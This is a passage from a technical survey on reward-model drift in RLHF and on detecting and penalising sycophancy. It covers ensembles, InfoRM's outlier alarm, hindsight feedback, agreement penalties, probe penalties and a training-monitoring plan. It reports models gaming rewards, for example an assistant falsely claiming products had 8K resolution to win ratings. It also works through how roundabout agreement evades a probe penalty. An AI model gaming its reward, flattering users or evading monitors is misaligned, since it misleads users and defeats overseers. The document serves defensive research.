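If the results hold more widely, a better rubric or test would improve a reward-seeking model's behavior whenever it expects to be graded. The developer would have much less reason to expect the same behavior on work that nobody grades.

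## Whether drift can be detected and corrected

A developer who suspects that a policy has drifted from human intent will probably look first at the comparisons already collected, which can reveal some kinds of drift but not a bias that all the annotators share.

The proof is short. Let $h$ be an answer's value by the standard of human intent, and suppose every annotator adds the same bias $b$, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula,

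$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(h_A+b_A)-(h_B+b_B)]}}$$

A second group of annotators could have no bias but have true values $h' = h + b$. Every comparison would have the same probability in both groups, so any dataset would be equally likely to come from either, whatever its size and whichever pairs the developer chose. A method that uses only comparisons therefore can't tell the groups apart, and if it recovers the right values for one group, it gets them wrong for the other.

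In the earlier example, annotators preferred agreement with a false claim 55 to 45, while people who knew the claim was false would have chosen the correction 95% of the time. The labels would look the same if informed people also preferred agreement 55 to 45. If annotators have different biases, their labels will conflict, but the conflict doesn't show who is right.

To detect a bias that annotators share, a developer needs either evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a known answer or the outcome of some advice, or an assumption, such as that a preference for longer answers is a mistake. Reward-model error is easier to find, because the developer can check the model's predictions against fresh labels from annotators.

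### Several reward models instead of one

Pooling old labels, restarting the policy and anticipating how its answers will retrain the reward model all address reward-model error. Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the reward models' scores diverge further.

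The researchers used reward models to select the best of N summaries of Reddit posts, then compared the selected summaries with the original policy's. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human labels. A language model that had not seen those labels found more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' mistakes.

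Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so each model's scores can have a different zero point. To make the scores easier to combine, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the models to give the two responses in each training pair scores that sum to roughly zero.

A developer can also score pessimistically by subtracting the standard deviation of the reward models' scores from their mean. If one reward model scores an answer 3 and the other four score it 0, the mean is 0.6 and the pessimistic score is −0.6. If all five mistakenly score it 2, the pessimistic score is still 2. In the experiments, using a more cautious rule instead of the mean usually made little difference.

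Reward models share mistakes, which explains why Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of them reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. The reward models had all learned from the same comparisons, and they made the same errors when extrapolating to policy answers that no longer resembled that data.

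### Looking for unusual answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove misleading features from the reward model itself. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, $S$, before scoring it. If $X$ is the full text and $Y$ is the annotator's choice, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \eta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

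Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors keeping information that predicts the choice, the second penalizes keeping anything else, and the coefficient $\eta$ sets how strong that penalty is. This design is called an information bottleneck.

The compressed answers also provide an alarm. Miao and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the compressed answers from the model before reinforcement learning, then measure how far each new answer $s$ lies from them:

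$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger if the original answers varied little in that direction. The method flags a new answer if fewer than 1% of the original answers would be expected to lie as far out. During training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. Subtracting a multiple of $D$ from the reward discourages the policy from giving answers that would be flagged.

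The researchers trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the results. On Llama 2 and helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 50.9% of comparisons against an averaged ensemble and lost 13.6%. On Qwen2.5 and harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

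GPT-4 also labelled which answers counted as reward hacking, using a list of familiar patterns such as excessive caution, repetition and straying from the question. The alarm is therefore credible for those patterns, but nobody has shown that it detects mistakes in fluent answers.

There are two reasons to doubt that the alarm would detect sycophancy. First, if annotators prefer agreement, then agreement helps predict their choices, and the bottleneck keeps that information. Second, the alarm checks answers one at a time. A policy that goes from agreeing with false claims 20% of the time to 93% may still give only the kinds of answers it gave before. If agreeing answers were originally no more unusual than the rest, the share of flagged answers would stay at about 1%.

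### Bringing in outside evidence about annotators

The most direct check on annotators is to include some comparisons with a known right answer. If annotators choose the wrong answer in 45% of 400 such comparisons, the developer knows their error rate on such questions to within about 5 percentage points. Applying that rate to other questions assumes that annotators behave the same way there, which they may not, especially if the test items are easy to recognise or cover only simple facts.

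Experts can extend the check to ordinary answers. Suppose annotators approve 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts re-examine a random 400 of them with sources and enough time. If the experts' approval rate on those 400 is 12 percentage points lower than the annotators', the developer can estimate that experts would approve 68% of the whole batch. This corrects the average with little expert work, but it doesn't show which of the other 9,600 answers are wrong, so it works better as a measurement than as a reward.

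A developer can also have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers, which Shapira and colleagues expect to reduce sycophancy. It could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to writers and to strangers. If writers choose the answer that agrees with the writer 60% of the time and strangers choose it 52% of the time, switching to strangers would cut that answer's reward lead from 0.41 to 0.08. Misconceptions that both groups hold would remain.

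### Feedback after the outcome

An annotator who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the annotator an outcome before the rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. The simulation may still be wrong, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, because the simulation doesn't use what the assistant told the customer about the product.

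They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the assistant can see. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes during training. When it rated conversations immediately, the assistant's ratings rose while customers' utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the model rated conversations after the simulated outcome, both ratings and utility rose.

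The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and participants rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
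| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility.

This is the strongest evidence so far that changing when people give feedback can reduce annotator error, but the task suits the method unusually well. The researchers assigned each requirement and used a table of product features to determine whether the purchase met it. The outcome of advice about a career or a quarrel is much harder to simulate, and any mistakes in the simulation become mistakes in the reward. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need other forms of simulation.

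Hindsight also corrects false beliefs about outcomes, but it doesn't correct changed preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob would be delighted with the conspiracy theories once they had converted him. There doesn't yet seem to be a published follow-up that trains a policy on outcomes real users lived with for weeks.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

A developer who knows which prompts contain false claims can penalise agreement with those claims during training. Too large a penalty would distort the policy more than necessary, so Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the rate of agreement from rising above the reference policy's.

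Let $p$ be the reference policy's rate of agreement on a prompt. As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer gives the optimal policy these odds of agreement:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{m_0}$$

These equal the original odds when $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} = m_0$. If agreement would have fallen anyway, no penalty is necessary, so

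$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

To see that no other correction changes the policy less, let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy without a penalty and $q^*$ its rate of agreement. Any other policy $\pi$ has its own rate $q$ and its own mix of answers within each group. The divergence between them splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*) + q\,D_1 + (1-q)\,D_0$$

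$D_1$ and $D_0$ are the divergences within the agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting the same amount from every agreeing answer doesn't change the relative odds within either group, so both divergences are zero. The remaining part is smallest when $q$ is as close to $q^*$ as the limit allows, so $q = p$ whenever $q^*$ is above $p$.

In the earlier example with a few exceptionally clear corrections, the smallest penalty is 0.40 when $\beta = 2$, well below the 0.7 difference in mean reward. When $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest penalty is zero, because agreement falls even without a penalty. A developer who changes $\beta$ therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

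Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that limits the average rate of agreement across all false-claim prompts. But the average can fall while agreement rises on some prompts. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the average fell slightly after one round, so the single penalty would be zero, and agreement would still rise on 35 of them.

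The result is also only theoretical so far. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not correct any already present in the reference policy. It depends on knowing which claims are false and which answers agree with them.

### Penalising what a probe detects

A developer could detect sycophantic agreement with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained one inside a reward model on about 400 labelled examples. A probe that detected only agreement would have penalised agreeing that the earth is round, so in some of the examples agreement was labelled sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. The best version classified 94% of test examples correctly.

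The researchers subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They set the multiple so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did across different answers to the same prompt. This is easy to do, but they didn't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, so theirs may be too large or too small.

In the test, a user asked for comments on a poem and said they liked it, disliked it or had no view. GPT-4 judged how often the comments were more positive when the user stated a view than when they had none. For Starling-LM, an existing chatbot, this happened 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points. The gap would be near zero for a model whose comments didn't depend on the user's opinion.

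On 300 poems, best-of-N selection with the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM widened this gap as N grew to 32. When the probe penalty was added, selection narrowed the gap instead. Starling's own reward model narrowed it even without the penalty, possibly because its training data contained no human labels, and narrowed it faster with the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether the penalty made the comments less useful in other ways, and left that trade-off for later work.

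Best-of-N selection is also an easy test for a probe, because the policy never trains against the probe. If one in a thousand of the policy's answers evades the probe, 32 samples will include such an answer only about 3% of the time, but reinforcement learning can make these answers common.

Suppose the reference policy corrects a false claim 80% of the time, agrees openly 19% of the time, and agrees 1% of the time in a roundabout way that the detector misses. Both kinds of agreement earn a reward 1 higher than correction, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The formula for a perfect detector gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the advantage of open agreement. Roundabout agreement escapes the penalty, so its probability relative to correction rises by a factor of 55. In the optimal policy, detected agreement falls from 19% to 12%, while total agreement rises from 20% to 48%.

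Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Carneiro, described in the Stanford course report *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?* When the reward included a sycophancy probe, the probe's score fell more than one standard deviation below the original model's, but an AI judge found no significant change in the answers. The experiment covered one model and one task, and Carneiro doesn't conclude that probe penalties are a bad idea in general. Still, the result is a good reason not to use the same detector to both train and monitor a policy.

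### A monitoring plan for repeated rounds

The following plan is for a developer who runs a new round every week or two. It compares the training reward with judgements not used in training. The thresholds are proposals, to be adjusted once the developer has seen how much each measure varies between identical runs.

| What to measure | Who or what judges | When | What should stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
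| Quality of the policy's latest answers | A separate reward model | Every few hundred steps | Its score falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises |
| Win rate against the first round's policy | New annotators | Every round | The win rate falls while the training reward rises |
| Share of answers that are wrong but approved | The same annotators, then experts | Every round | The share is 2.5 points above its first-round level |
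| Effect of the user's stated opinion | Experts, helped by a detector kept out of training | Every round | Answers follow the user's opinion significantly more than in the first round |
| Ratings at the time and a week later | A random sample of users | Every round | First ratings rise while later ratings fall |

The separate reward model should come from a different pretraining run than the training reward model and learn from labels that model never used. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that otherwise the two will miss many of the same errors. Running the separate model takes little enough compute to do during training, alongside simple counts of length, lists and emojis. If a count doubles, someone should read a sample of the answers before training continues, although the increase doesn't prove harm.

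For the third measure, the developer holds out 1,600 prompts per round with answers that experts can check. The prompts are drawn from real use so that the policy is unlikely to recognise them as a test. As in the experiments proposed earlier, new annotators and experts both judge the policy's answers, and the experts don't see the annotators' verdicts.

If 15% of first-round answers are wrong but approved, a rise of 2.5 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 40 checks, so the developer should pause and repeat the measurement on new prompts before discarding a round. The rule would catch a true rise of 4 points nearly nine times in ten. At 15 minutes per answer, each round would take 400 hours of the experts' time, which is the plan's main burden.

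Each round should be compared with the first, because comparing it only with the previous round can miss slow drift. An increase of 2 points per round would never reach a 2.5-point threshold between consecutive rounds, but would add up to 10 points in five rounds. Annotators should also rejudge some first-round answers each round, to show whether their own standards have changed.

The test for deference to users' opinions uses groups of prompts that differ only in what the user claims to believe. For factual questions, some users should state the truth, because otherwise a model that had learned to contradict everyone would pass. For poems and other matters of taste, testers don't need to know the right answer. They only need to assume that a poem's quality doesn't depend on whether the user likes it, which they can't establish from comparisons alone. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests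 to its release process after the GPT-4o episode, but testing in every round of training would detect the problem earlier.

Developers should replace half of the held-out prompts every round, because repeatedly choosing the version that does best on the same prompts is in effect training on them, even if none of them enters the training data. They should also keep a separate set unused until they are considering a release. If the policy does clearly worse on that set than on the regular held-out prompts, the regular prompts are no longer a reliable measure.

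The correction after stopping training depends on which judgements diverged. If the training reward rises while new annotators' approval falls, the reward model is mispredicting what annotators approve. The developer should return to an earlier version of the policy, have the recent answers labelled and retrain the reward model on all the labels. If annotators' approval rises while the experts find more wrong answers, more labels from the same annotators would reinforce the mistake. Before resuming training, the developer should change the guidelines, the annotators or the information they see, and check on the experts' sample that annotators now reject the answers that were wrongly approved before.
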